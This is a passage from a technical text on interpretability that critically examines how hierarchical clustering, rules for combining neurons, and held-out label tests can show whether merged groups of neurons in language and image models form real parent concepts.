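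The 239,616 MLP neurons of Gemma-2-2B form about 28.7 billion pairs, and storing a four-byte distance for each pair takes about 115 gigabytes, so researchers often reduce the number of items first. Yu and colleagues, who looked for groups of neurons in Qwen2.5 models, ran some of their slower comparison methods on 10,000 group averages found by *k-means*. This method picks $k$ centres, assigns each neuron to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats the last two steps. The drawback for the weekday question is that "Monday" and "Tuesday" may already be in the same leaf before the tree is built, in which case nobody can examine their merge.

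### Splitting from the top

*Divisive* clustering starts with all neurons in one group and splits it repeatedly. Trying every split quickly becomes impractical, because $n$ neurons can be divided in two in $2^{n-1}-1$ ways, which is 31 for six neurons and about $6\times10^{29}$ for a hundred. Bisecting k-means, a common shortcut, runs k-means with two centres, then splits one of the resulting groups in the same way, and so on.

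Neither agglomerative nor divisive clustering can undo an earlier step. An agglomerative program that pairs "Monday" with "meeting" early can't separate them later, and a divisive program that puts "Monday" and "Tuesday" on different sides of the first split can't reunite them in any group below the root. Divisive methods choose the broad divisions first, using all the neurons, so they suit someone who wants a few large groups. The weekday question is mostly about small merges near the leaves, so agglomerative clustering is the more natural choice for it.

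### Choosing a cut

A finished tree contains a grouping for every number of groups from 1 to $n$. Researchers usually report only one or a few of these, so where they cut the tree determines which groups anyone tries to interpret. Watanabe showed 4, 8 and 16 groups for the digit network and 3, 6 and 12 for the vegetable-price network because these were easy to display. Others use a score to choose the cut.

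The *silhouette score* compares a neuron's average distance to the rest of its own group, $a_i$, with its average distance to the nearest other group, $b_i$:

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 for each neuron, and is then averaged over all neurons. In the invented example, if the tree is cut into three groups, "Monday" is 0.2 from "Tuesday" and on average 0.6 from the weekend days, so it scores 0.67. The average over all six neurons is 0.68. With two groups, days and languages, the average falls to 0.63. Someone using the score to choose the cut would stop at three groups and never look at the group of all four days, even though "days of the week" is as recognisable a concept as any in the tree. The score is higher for compact, well-separated groups, and a broader concept is often less compact than a narrow one.

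Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed the *gap statistic*, which compares the data with simulated data that have no clusters:

$$\text{Gap}(k)=E^*\big[\log W_k\big]-\log W_k$$

Here $W_k$ is the spread within groups when there are $k$ of them, and $E^*$ is the average over the simulations. Their rule picks the smallest $k$ whose gap is at least the gap for $k+1$ minus one standard error. It has the advantage over the silhouette that it can pick one group, meaning that the data show no clusters.

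The number of groups can depend on the rule used to read the gaps. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* describes five rules and includes a practice series of eight gap values: 2, 3, 5, 4, 7, 8, 5, 4. With the standard errors supplied, the 2001 rule picks three groups. Taking the highest value picks six, and taking the smallest number of groups whose gap is within one standard error of the highest picks five. The simulated data are also an easy comparison for neurons to pass, because the software scatters points evenly in a box. Real neurons share topics, layers and inputs, any of which could make them cluster more than evenly scattered points without producing a recognisable concept.

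Both scores assume that one number of groups, or one height, suits the whole tree. Suppose the network also had two tight groups of programming languages that merged at 0.3. Under average linkage, the four days come together only at 0.6, so a cut high enough to keep them together would also merge the two language groups. A cut low enough to separate those groups would break up the days. *Dynamic Tree Cut* (Langfelder, Zhang and Horvath, 2009) avoids this problem with *dynamic tree cutting*, a method developed for groups of genes that uses each branch's shape to decide where to cut.

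One of its two versions works up from the bottom of the tree. A branch qualifies as a cluster if it has enough members, contains no merge above a set height, has a tight core, and joins the rest of the tree well above the typical distance within that core. When two qualifying branches meet, the program closes them as separate clusters. If either branch doesn't qualify, it merges them into one. Leaves that join above two closed clusters stay unassigned unless the user turns on a second step that assigns them to the nearest cluster if it is close enough. The deepSplit setting, from 0 to 3, controls how readily the program splits branches.

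Langfelder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify the best grouping and leaves the choice of settings to the user. They suggest making too many clusters and then merging those that outside evidence doesn't distinguish. For genes, that evidence might be known biological functions. If the neurons' labels were used instead, as could easily happen, the result would be circular, like a tree built from descriptions.

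### A tree of steering sets

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) used dynamic tree cutting on a language model. They looked for small sets of neurons where adding a chosen amount to each neuron's activation makes the model write about a given concept. Their neurons are single entries in the outputs of attention heads, not MLP units. For Gemma-2-9B, they kept 150 concepts that this steering worked well for, each with a set of 256 neurons. They defined the distance between two concepts as 1 minus the Jaccard index of their neuron sets, so the leaves of the tree are concepts and one neuron can belong to many leaves.

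They built the tree with average linkage and set both the minimum cluster size and deepSplit to 3. The result was 26 clusters covering 135 concepts, with 15 left unassigned. (With a minimum of three, a pair such as Monday and Tuesday could never be a cluster by itself.)

Ernst and colleagues judge most of the clusters to be highly coherent. Some clearly are, such as one with five concepts about reports, journals, data sets and research findings. Others are harder to name, such as a cluster of three that combines divine beings and celestial objects, night-time, and elegant style. The largest cluster has 14 concepts, including security, real estate, past-tense verbs and cities. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, nine concepts from law and finance share a cluster with temperature measurements. The researchers don't compare the clusters with random groups of concepts, so it is unclear how much coherence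 the tree adds.

Two features of the set-up could also affect the overlap. Another language model wrote the example texts from descriptions of the concepts, so concepts with similar descriptions probably got similar texts, and this alone could lead the method to similar neurons. Also, 81 neurons appear in more than 80% of the sets, and two concepts that shared only those neurons would have a Jaccard index of about 0.19 even if they were unrelated. Ernst and colleagues list only the final clusters and don't interpret the merges inside or above them, so their result is evidence about whether groups are coherent but provides little evidence about parent concepts.

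### Why separate runs need not nest

Running a flat method such as k-means with 10 groups and then with 20 often fails to produce a hierarchy, even if each run finds the best possible grouping, because the smaller groups may not fit inside the larger ones. For example, take six neurons at positions 1 to 6 on a line. The best two groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the best three are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. The group {3, 4} has one neuron in each of the two larger groups, so neither can be its parent.

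Arutyunova and Röglin (2022), in *The Price of Hierarchical Clustering*, call two groupings "hierarchically compatible" if every group in the finer one lies inside a single group of the coarser one. The best groupings for different numbers of groups generally aren't compatible, so a tree must contain a worse grouping at some level. On the line, a tree that starts from the three pairs can reach two groups only by joining neighbouring pairs, which gives a total spread of 5.5 instead of 4. If we judge a grouping by the width of its widest group, then for some data sets every tree has a level where that width is nearly $3+2\sqrt2\approx5.83$ times that of the best flat grouping with the same number of groups. Arutyunova and Röglin also proved that some tree always stays within this factor at every level, provided the distance is a metric, which $1-\rho$ is not. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026)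 studies the same trade-off for k-median, another way of scoring groupings.

Practical methods add another source of mismatch, since k-means can settle on different groups from different random starts. So if someone wants to claim that group A at one size splits into groups B and C at another, the claim needs a check on the neurons themselves. A simple one is to ask, for each fine group $V$, what share of its neurons came from a single coarse group $U$:

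$$c(V)=\max_U \frac{|U\cap V|}{|V|}$$

If the runs are nested, this is 1 for every fine group. Random assignment to ten equal coarse groups would make it a little above 0.1.

### Function modules in Qwen2.5

Yu and colleagues read a hierarchy from separate runs of this kind. Their method divides the neurons and the input texts at the same time. Each module $k$ consists of a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of texts $S_k$, and every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module. The number of modules, $K$, is an input. The program tries to maximise

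$$\mathcal L=\xi\cdot B,\qquad B=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

where $\xi$ is the average activation over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module. $B$ is high if the modules are similar in size, which stops the program from making one giant module and many tiny ones. Starting from a rough grouping, such as one from k-means, the program moves each neuron in turn to the module that raises $\mathcal L$ most. It then does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

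For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Yu and colleagues compared runs with $K=10$, 15 and 20 modules. A language model labelled each module after reading the texts that most activated it. The run with $K=10$ had a module labelled "Algorithmic Programming", and the run with $K=20$ had several narrower ones, including "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming". Modules for creative, formal and professional writing likewise replaced a general "Writing" module. The researchers describe this as a clear functional hierarchy.

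The evidence that the neurons form a hierarchy is weak, although the labels look like one. The runs are separate, and nothing in the method makes the modules from one run nest inside those from another. Yu and colleagues also don't report how many neurons from the programming module ended up in the narrower programming modules. They base their argument on the labels and on plots of the neurons coloured by module.

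The choice of texts also makes such labels likely. The texts came in equal numbers from seven categories, including coding and writing. If a program divides these texts into 20 groups, several groups will probably come from the same category, and a labeller will tend to label them as narrower kinds of coding or writing. This could happen even if the neurons had been completely reshuffled between runs.

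The controls don't settle the matter. Yu and colleagues compared their method with five other clustering algorithms, including agglomerative clustering with Ward's method. They trained a simple classifier to predict the category of held-out texts from the average activation of each module. On the 3B model, the classifier's accuracy with their modules was 74.3% at $K=10$ and 81.4% at $K=20$, against 72.6% and 78.9% with the agglomerative groups. Chance would be about 14%, but randomly chosen groups of neurons might do much better than chance, and the researchers report no random or shuffled groups. They also don't switch off any module to see what the model loses. The comparison suggests that they could have had nested groups for a loss of only two or three percentage points in accuracy, because cutting one Ward tree at 10 and then at 20 groups guarantees nesting.

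### Neurons that belong in two places

Yu and colleagues justify putting each neuron in one module by saying that this captures its main function and that researchers can look for its other functions afterwards. A tree makes the same simplification for each neuron, and the effects extend beyond that neuron.

Suppose a neuron for "ruby" responds to both the programming language and the gemstone. Its distance is 0.40 from the neurons for "Python" and "JavaScript", and 0.41 from those for "emerald" and "sapphire". The two language neurons are 0.1 apart, the two gemstone neurons are 0.2 apart, and each language neuron is 0.95 from each gemstone neuron. The languages merge first, then the gemstones, and at 0.40 "ruby" joins the languages. The gemstone group is left without "ruby" because of a difference of 0.01, which a slightly different sample of text could reverse.

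The misplaced neuron also pulls the two groups together. Without "ruby", programming languages and gemstones would merge at 0.95 under any of the first three linkages. With it, they merge at 0.77 under average linkage and at 0.41 under single linkage. The dendrogram then makes the two groups look fairly closely related, although they share only one ambiguous word.

One partial remedy is to leave such a neuron unassigned, as dynamic tree cutting allows. Another is to report how close it came to joining another group. The steering sets of Ernst and colleagues avoid the problem for neurons by letting sets overlap. In a tree, each of the 81 widely shared neurons would have had to go under a single branch. Using a lattice instead of a tree also avoids the problem.

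### Checking stability

Small differences can move a neuron from one branch to another, so we need a measure of how far to trust the tree. The *cophenetic distance* between two neurons is the height at which they first share a group. The *cophenetic correlation* measures how closely the tree reproduces the original distances. It is the Pearson correlation between the cophenetic distances and the original ones, over all pairs of neurons.

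For the six invented neurons, the correlation is 0.985 under average linkage, 0.975 under single linkage and 0.974 under complete linkage. A tree in which all four days joined at one height of 0.48, with no separate groups for working days and weekend days, would still score 0.92, because the eight large distances between days and languages dominate the correlation. A high value therefore provides little support for any particular merge near the leaves. It also doesn't show that the distance measure was a good choice, since a tree can reproduce a misleading table of distances perfectly.

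Resampling the inputs tests individual merges. Each round draws a new sample of the same size from the original texts, with repeats allowed, then recomputes the distances and rebuilds the tree. After a few hundred rounds, each parent group's score is the share of trees in which exactly the same set of neurons reappears as a group. This is too strict for large groups, because one stray neuron counts as a failure. A fairer measure is the group's highest Jaccard overlap with any group in the new tree. The sampling should draw whole documents instead of single tokens, because tokens from the same document are far from independent, and treating them as independent makes the tree look more stable than it is.

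The number of texts matters a lot when correlations are weak. The standard error of a correlation is roughly $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt K$ for $K$ independent inputs. With 100 texts, the average correlations of the semantic-role neurons in the previous section (0.24 and 0.10) would have standard errors of nearly 0.1, so neurons would often merge with the wrong partners. With 10,000 texts, the error falls to about 0.01. These figures assume well-behaved data, and neurons that are rarely active need more texts.

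A merge can appear in every resample and still be meaningless. The root always reappears because it contains every neuron. Lower in the tree, two neurons that respond to unrelated words will keep merging if both words appear in the same standard page footer.

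## What a merged group stands for

When a clustering program merges two groups, it returns a longer list of neurons but no rule for when the merged group counts as active. Without such a rule, the group has no activating set to compare with "weekday". Researchers use three rules: a group can count as active when any of its neurons is active, when all of them are, or when a weighted sum of their activations is high enough. Adding neurons broadens the activating set under the "any" rule and narrows it under the "all" rule, so the same merge can seem to form a broader concept or a narrower one.

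### Any, all or a weighted sum

For a group $G$ whose neurons have activating sets $N_i$, the three rules give these sets of inputs:

$$\text{any: }\bigcup_{i\in G}N_i\qquad\quad \text{all: }\bigcap_{i\in G}N_i\qquad\quad \text{sum: }\Big\{x:\ \sum_{i\in G}w_i\,a_i(x)\ge t\Big\}$$

The "any" rule gives the union of the neurons' sets, and the "all" rule gives their intersection. The sum requires choosing the weights $w_i$ and the threshold $t$.

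If neurons are either on or off, the other two rules, "or" and "and", are special cases of the sum. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), a work on the early neuron models of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, describes a unit that adds two inputs. The unit computes "or" if it needs a total of at least one, and "and" if it needs a total of at least two. With five on/off neurons, requiring a total of at least three would mean that at least three of them must be on.

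Real neurons have graded outputs, so one very active neuron can reach the threshold alone, and several weakly active ones can reach it together, as with "social security" in the first section. Of the three rules, sums are the closest to what a network does, because the next layer adds activations. Sums are also common in practice. For example, Yu and colleagues summarised each module in Qwen2.5 by its average activation, which is a sum with equal weights.

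Adding a neuron to a union can only expand the set of inputs that activate the group, while adding one to an intersection can only shrink it. A sum with positive weights and a fixed threshold behaves like a union here, provided activations are never negative. An average can expand or shrink the set, because adding a mostly inactive neuron lowers the average.

These effects are large. If each neuron is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, a union of 100 neurons is active on 63% of tokens, while an intersection of two is active on 0.01%. Neurons in the same group are active together more often than this, but their unions still grow and their intersections still shrink as groups merge. Near the root of a tree, the union covers almost every input and the intersection covers almost none. If groups are read as intersections, the broadest concepts are therefore at the leaves of the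 dendrogram. If one neuron is active only on "Monday" and another only on "Tuesday", their intersection is empty, so their parent doesn't stand for anything under the "all" rule.

### Two neurons that detect days

In an invented sample of 1,000 tokens, 100 name days of the week. Neurons A and B are each active on 40 tokens; 36 of A's tokens and 34 of B's are days. Both neurons are active on 10 of the same tokens, all of them days. The union therefore has $40+40-10=70$ tokens, including $36+34-10=60$ days.

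*Precision* is the share of a group's active tokens that belong to the concept, and *recall* is the share of the concept's tokens on which the group is active. The F1 score combines the two.

| | Active tokens | Days among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A alone** | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| **B alone** | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| **Union** | 70 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
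| **Intersection** | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The union finds far more of the days than either neuron does, with almost no loss of precision. The intersection has no false positives but misses 90% of the days. Which is better depends on the purpose, but only the union could be called broader than its children. Even then, the concept itself is no broader, because A and B were both incomplete detectors of days and the union is a more complete one.

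A weighted sum can do better than both, depending on how active the neurons are. Suppose each neuron outputs 1 on the days it alone detects, 0.4 on its mistakes, and 0.3 on the ten shared days. A plain sum with a threshold of 0.5 accepts all 60 days, because the two outputs on each shared day add up to 0.6, and rejects all ten mistakes. A union can't do this, whatever the neurons' thresholds, because any threshold low enough to accept the shared days would also accept mistakes.

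Zhang and colleagues tested intersections of features in trained SAEs, using vectors from ten classes of photographs and from Yelp review sentences with one to five stars. For each class, they ranked the SAE's features by how well they matched it, then required the top few to be active together. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, F1 rose from 0.446 with one feature to 0.768 with five. For one-star reviews, it rose from 0.541 with one to 0.590 with three. But in the sparsest SAEs, where few features are active on any input, adding features usually made the match worse, because each feature covered a different part of the class and few inputs activated all of them.

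In the ReLU SAEs, one of the two types trained, 13 of the 15 classes got their best score from several features. But across both types, 12 of the 15 did best with a single feature from the other type, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input. So a concept doesn't always need a group of features.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that if an intersection of activating sets contains two inputs, it must contain every input whose vector lies between them. This is because the activating set of a ReLU feature is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For example, an intersection that covers both "Monday" and "Tuesday" would also cover any unrelated token whose vector lay between theirs.

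The threshold for counting a neuron as active can make its concept broader or narrower, even without a merge. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided the activations of each neuron in an image network into five ranges and labelled each range separately. In ReLU layers, weaker activations tended to correspond to general concepts such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones to more specific objects. One neuron's higher activations corresponded to streets in increasingly specific settings. A parent group can therefore look broader than its children only because its threshold is lower. A fair comparison requires fixing the thresholds before the merge.

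### Labels that contain "or"

A serious weakness of the union is that it can score well even when the merged neurons don't belong together. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tokens are programming code, and neuron C is active on 40 of those and on nothing else. A and C are never active together, so their union has 80 tokens. It detects days poorly, with a precision of 0.45, but it detects "days or code" with a precision of $76/80=0.95$ and a recall of $76/200=0.38$. That precision is higher than the 0.86 that the union of A and B achieved for days.

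This follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose one label fits $h_1$ of the $n_1$ inputs that activate one neuron, and another label fits $h_2$ of the $n_2$ inputs that activate the other. If the neurons are never active together, joining the labels with "or" gives a precision of at least

$$\frac{h_1+h_2}{n_1+n_2}\;\ge\;\min\Big(\frac{h_1}{n_1},\frac{h_2}{n_2}\Big)$$

If the two concepts don't overlap either, the same argument works for recall, with the sizes of the concepts in the denominators. The combined label can never score below the worse of the two labels it joins. So if the leaves of a tree have good labels, every merge above them, however absurd, will pass a test that allows "or" labels.

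Such a test also selects the wrong label when the merge is sensible. The union of perfect detectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" fits "Monday or Tuesday" perfectly. If the five working days are equally common, it fits "weekday" with a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.4. Choosing the label with the best overlap therefore gives the list instead of the parent concept.

Researchers have long used "or" labels to describe single neurons. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for formulas that match the image regions where a neuron activates. They started from concepts that people had marked in the images, such as "water", and added one concept at a time with "and", "or" or "not", keeping the ten best formulas at each step. For 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes, the average overlap between formula and neuron (the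 Jaccard index) rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

Some of the longer formulas were real improvements over single labels. For one neuron, the best single label was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. The ten-concept formula had an overlap of 0.17. It included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places, and excluded football fields and railings. Most of the included places could be called "sports fields", which a person would recognise as a broader concept.

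The formula alone doesn't show whether such a name exists. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 others, 50 had formulas made of obviously related words. Another 28 had formulas whose words looked unrelated, although the images had something in common. The neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for example, detected vertical rails. The image collection had no label for vertical rails, so the search could only list things that have them. The last ten responded to narrower versions of a labelled concept, such as water or a river that isn't blue. Concepts that look unrelated can therefore share a real property, and banning "or" from formulas would reject some good groups.

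The overlap score doesn't distinguish these cases either. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas raise the score artificially, and they found that most labels from the 2020 method used "or". In their own experiment, which limited formulas to three concepts, labels for the weakest range of activations had the highest average overlap, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest range. Yet in a sample of 128 neurons, 93% of the weakest ranges had generic labels, typically lists of colours such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". When they ran the method on untrained networks, every range got labels of this kind. Weak activations and common colours both cover large parts of most images, so they overlap heavily whether or not the neuron detects colour.

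Part of the problem is that the 1,105 concepts in the scene experiment can be joined in threes with "or" in about 224 million ways, and some of these lists will overlap well with almost anything. No search tries them all. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed a method that always finds the best formula within the usual restrictions, and found that when concepts overlapped, 10 to 40% of the formulas from the older kind of search were not the best available. The words in a published formula therefore depend partly on how the search was done.

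Together, "and", "or" and "not" can express any rule about which neurons are on and which are off, as *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* explains, although the rule may be extremely long. A researcher who chooses how to combine the neurons after seeing the data can therefore fit almost any concept that the neurons distinguish, so it makes sense to choose "any", "all" or a particular sum in advance.

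A better test of a label is whether it predicts something that the list doesn't. "Vertical rails" predicts that the neuron will be active on a barred window, which is not a cradle, a bus or a fire escape. Similarly, "weekday" predicts that the merged group will be active on "Wednesday". For perfect "Monday" and "Tuesday" neurons this prediction is false, because a union contains only what is in at least one of its children. If "weekday" is the right parent for them, something other than the union has to define it.

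### The neurons that two children share

*Formal concept analysis* is a branch of mathematics that organises objects by the attributes that they have in common. Zhang and colleagues apply it with inputs as the objects and neurons as the attributes. They use two maps, one from sets of inputs to sets of neurons and one in the other direction:

$$f(A)=\{i:\ A\subseteq N_i\}\qquad\qquad g(M)=\bigcap_{i\in M}N_i$$

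The map $f$ collects the neurons that are active on every input in $A$. The map $g$ collects the inputs that activate every neuron in $M$, and if $M$ is empty it returns all inputs. The two maps fit together as follows:

$$A\subseteq g(M)\iff M\subseteq f(A)$$

This holds because both sides mean that every neuron in $M$ is active on every input in $A$. Mathematicians call such a pair of maps a *Galois connection*. It makes precise how, under the "all" rule, a larger set of inputs has fewer neurons in common, and the same is true with neurons and inputs swapped.

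A set of inputs is *describable* if it equals $g(M)$ for some set of neurons $M$. The smallest describable set that contains $A$ is $g(f(A))$. It contains $A$ because the neurons in $f(A)$ are active on all of $A$. It is the smallest because, if another set $g(M)$ contains $A$, then every neuron in $M$ is also in $f(A)$. Inputs in $g(f(A))$ activate all of these neurons, so they are also in $g(M)$.

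Now take two child concepts, $C_1$ and $C_2$. A neuron is active on all of both only if it is active on all of each, so $f(C_1\cup C_2)=f(C_1)\cap f(C_2)$. The smallest describable set that contains both children is called their *join*:

$$C_1\vee C_2=g\big(f(C_1)\cap f(C_2)\big)$$

The join depends only on the neurons that the children share. It always contains the plain union of the children and is often larger.

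A small invented network shows the difference. It has five neurons and sees five tokens:

| Neuron | "Monday" | "Tuesday" | "Wednesday" | "Saturday" | "Python" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | active | | | | |
| **Tuesday** | | active | | | |
| **Working day** | active | active | active | | |
| **Any day** | active | active | active | active | |
| **Python** | | | | | active |

The tokens "Monday" and "Tuesday" both activate the working-day and any-day neurons, and each also activates the neuron for its own day. The inputs that activate both shared neurons are "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". So the join adds "Wednesday", which the plain union lacks, and matches the idea of a weekday much better.

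If the network had no working-day neuron, the only shared neuron would be the any-day one, and the join would also include "Saturday". If it had neither, the two tokens would share no neurons and the join would contain every token. The join of "Monday" and "Python" contains every token even in the full network, which is reasonable for an arbitrary pair. With this definition, the parent can be just a list of its children only if some combination of neurons picks out exactly that list.

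The definition doesn't remove the problem of polysemantic neurons. Suppose the network also had a neuron that was active only on "Monday" and "Python". The join of the two tokens would then be exactly those two tokens, and we would again get "days or code", this time defined by the network's own neurons.

If a tree merges the Monday neuron with the Tuesday neuron, the group's union is "Monday" and "Tuesday", and its intersection is empty. Neither gives "weekday", which in this network depends on a third neuron outside the group. A tree built from overlapping activating sets might not pair the two day neurons, because the Jaccard index is 0 between Monday and Tuesday but one third between Monday and working day. With average linkage, the working-day and any-day neurons merge first, and the Monday and Tuesday neurons then join that group one at a time, so they are never siblings.

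Sibling groups in a tree have no members in common, but neurons elsewhere in the network may be active on both groups' inputs. Looking for these shared neurons tests a parent concept more directly than reading the list of merged members. Some language models have shared neurons for weekdays. InceptionV1 has one for dog heads facing either way, although it is in a later layer than the neurons for each direction.

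The exact version of this theory is too strict for real data. If the working-day neuron missed a single "Tuesday", it would no longer count as shared, and the join could become a much larger set. In their experiments on a language model, Zhang and colleagues therefore count a neuron as covering a concept if it is active on 70% of the concept's tokens. This makes the method usable, but the Galois connection no longer holds exactly. For example, a neuron that is active on every Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday but never on "Monday" would still count as covering "weekday", because it covers 80% of it.

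A broad feature in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, and the broad feature's activating set is then roughly the union of theirs. Zhang and colleagues point out that this union needn't be a join in the larger SAE. If the broad feature is gone and no shared features replace it, the larger SAE may have nothing that describes the parent group, even though one can still form that group by listing the narrower features.

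### NeurFlow

The image method *NeurFlow* shows how easy it is to confuse different interpretations of a group. It arranges groups of neurons in a tree that follows the order of layers, for one image class at a time, such as "bee". The researchers take images that the network assigns to the class and cut them into about 2,500 overlapping patches, at full, half and quarter size. They define a neuron's concept as the 50 patches that activate it most.

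Next they look for each neuron's *core concept neurons*. These are up to $\tau$ neurons in the previous layer (usually 16) whose removal would change the neuron's concept most. If $V_a$ is the set of top patches of neuron $a$, and $V_a^{-S}$ is the set after switching off the neurons in $S$, the ideal choice is

$$S_a=\underset{|S|\le\tau}{\arg\min}\ \big|V_a^{-S}\cap V_a\big|$$

Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the program estimates how much each earlier neuron contributes to neuron $a$. It raises the activations from zero to their actual values in 50 steps and adds up the effect on $a$. It then keeps the $\tau$ neurons with the largest estimates and repeats this for each of them, working backwards from the output for "bee" to earlier layers.

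Since many neurons are polysemantic, the program then sorts each neuron's 50 patches into *semantic groups* by agglomerative clustering, using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters. The search starts at two clusters, so even a neuron with a single theme gets at least two semantic groups. A second round of clustering compares the semantic groups of different neurons. Neurons are grouped together if they have semantic groups in the same cluster, so a polysemantic neuron can belong to several groups of neurons. This is a sensible way to avoid the "ruby" problem from the previous section.

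The concept of a group of neurons is the union of the patches in its members' matching semantic groups. To name it, the researchers show the patches to GPT-4o and ask it to describe their common features in one or two sentences. They tell it that there are outliers and that it may ignore those that don't fit the common theme. Asking for common features discourages labels of the form "A or B", but letting GPT-4o ignore outliers makes it easier for it to give a mixed union a clean name.

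To decide whether a new patch $v$ contains the group's concept, however, *NeurFlow* uses a score that behaves much more like an intersection. It divides each neuron's activation by the highest value that the neuron reaches on any patch, and takes the geometric mean:

$$M(v)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{s\in G}\log\frac{|a_s(v)|}{\max a_s}\Big)$$

If four neurons are at 0.9 of their maximum and a fifth is at 0.01, the score is 0.37, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.72. If the fifth is silent, the score is zero. The researchers recognise that one neuron can spoil the result, so they use only the five closest to the group's centre, but all five still have to be active.

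The name and the score can therefore refer to different sets of inputs. In the invented sample of 1,000 tokens, anyone naming neurons A and B this way would look at all 70 tokens in their union, but the geometric mean would be above zero on only the ten shared tokens. The mismatch may be smaller in *NeurFlow*, because the clustering puts patches together when they produce similar activations across the whole layer, so the members of a group probably tend to be active together. The paper doesn't report how much the two sets overlap.

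*NeurFlow* tests the core neurons more than the names, using two image classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. In one test, the researchers chose 50 target neurons from ten classes and compared each target's core neurons with 100 random sets of the same size from the same layer. In every layer tested, removing the core neurons changed the target's top patches more, on average, than removing a random set. A few random sets changed them more than the core neurons did, but by negligible amounts.

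In a second test, on 50 random classes, they switched off the core neurons, and accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of random neurons. The largest difference was in a late layer of GoogLeNet, where accuracy dropped to nearly zero without the core neurons but barely changed without the random ones. When they instead switched off everything except the core neurons, the networks kept much more of their accuracy than with only random neurons left, although the results were less stable with just four or eight core neurons per target. Adding 50% more neurons made almost no difference in ResNet50 and helped noticeably at only one layer of GoogLeNet.

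These results are good evidence that the core neurons are important for the classes they were chosen for, but not that the merged groups have the right meaning. The random sets of neurons in these tests control for importance, because most neurons in a layer have little to do with bees. To test the meaning of a merged group, one would need to merge core neurons that *don't* belong together and check whether the result is harder to name. The next section describes this kind of control.

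*NeurFlow* comes closest to testing meaning in an experiment on images that ResNet50 wrongly classified as bees. In a late layer, the method found three groups, which the researchers describe as pink petals, green background and the bee itself. Most of the misclassified images scored high for petals and green background. Switching off either of those two groups changed the prediction from "bee" to another class, while switching off random neurons had a negligible effect. The images whose "bee" output fell most when a group was switched off also contained the feature that group is named after. These results support the group names, at least for this class. But each name covers a single visual theme, and the experiment doesn't compare a group with the narrower parts that went into it.

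The parent groups in *NeurFlow* don't answer the weekday question either. The petal group's parent is a group in a later layer that takes input from it. The parent's patches come from its own neurons, so they needn't include the petal patches. The relevant merges happen inside the clustering step, which joins semantic groups from different neurons within a layer. The program keeps one flat set of these groups and discards the merges above it. If two of the groups had been pink petals and yellow petals, the researchers wouldn't have seen whether the next merge made "flowers".

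## Testing a merge against an arbitrary union

People can find a label for almost any group of neurons, so a merge needs a test that it could fail. Someone has to commit to a label, use it to predict activations on inputs not used to choose it, and do the same for other merges.

### From a merge to a prediction

The test has five steps:

1. Split the documents into three parts. Build the tree on the first part, and decide when a merged group counts as active ("any", "all" or a particular sum, with fixed thresholds).
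2. Merge two sibling groups. Show a labeller inputs from the second part that activate the merged group and inputs that don't, and ask for one short label without "or", since a list of the children's labels would fit any merge.
3. Give only the label to a different person or model, who predicts which inputs in the third part activate the merged group.
4. Compare the predictions with the actual activations.
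5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for control merges, without telling the labeller or the predictor which merges come from the tree.

The labeller must be free to answer "no pattern", which counts as a failure.

Splitting the documents prevents *double dipping*, which *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (Wu, Bien and Panigrahi, 2025) describes as using the same data to find clusters and to validate them. For example, suppose 100 neurons are independent of one another, and someone measures their correlations on 100 texts. By chance alone, the closest of the 4,950 pairs will have a correlation of about 0.36. The program will merge that pair first, although its expected correlation on new texts is zero.

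Zhang and colleagues, whose lattices the previous section described, applied steps 2 to 4 to single SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. Their labeller, the language model Claude Haiku 5.5, saw 30 tokens that activated a feature and 30 that didn't. The two sets were similar in length, frequency and whether the tokens were English words, so a rule couldn't succeed on those properties alone. The model then tried to write a rule of at most 20 words that separated the sets. In a separate query, it used only the rule to pick out the held-out tokens that activated the feature. It found a rule for 79% of randomly chosen features, but only 26% of the features had a rule that passed the held-out test, so about two thirds of the rules failed before any features were merged.

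The proportion of active tokens in the held-out sample also affects how accurate a label appears. If a merged group is active on 1% of tokens, and its label matches 90% of those tokens and 10% of all others, the label is right 90% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens. In ordinary text, only about 8% of the tokens it matches would activate the group. This bias helps explain why the rule for the letter "b" in the first section did much worse on the whole vocabulary than on held-out tokens. For features of this kind, the broad description "contains the letter" scored 0.78 on a balanced sample, while "starts with the letter" scored only 0.56. A parent's label is usually broad, so balanced samples would favour the labels being tested.

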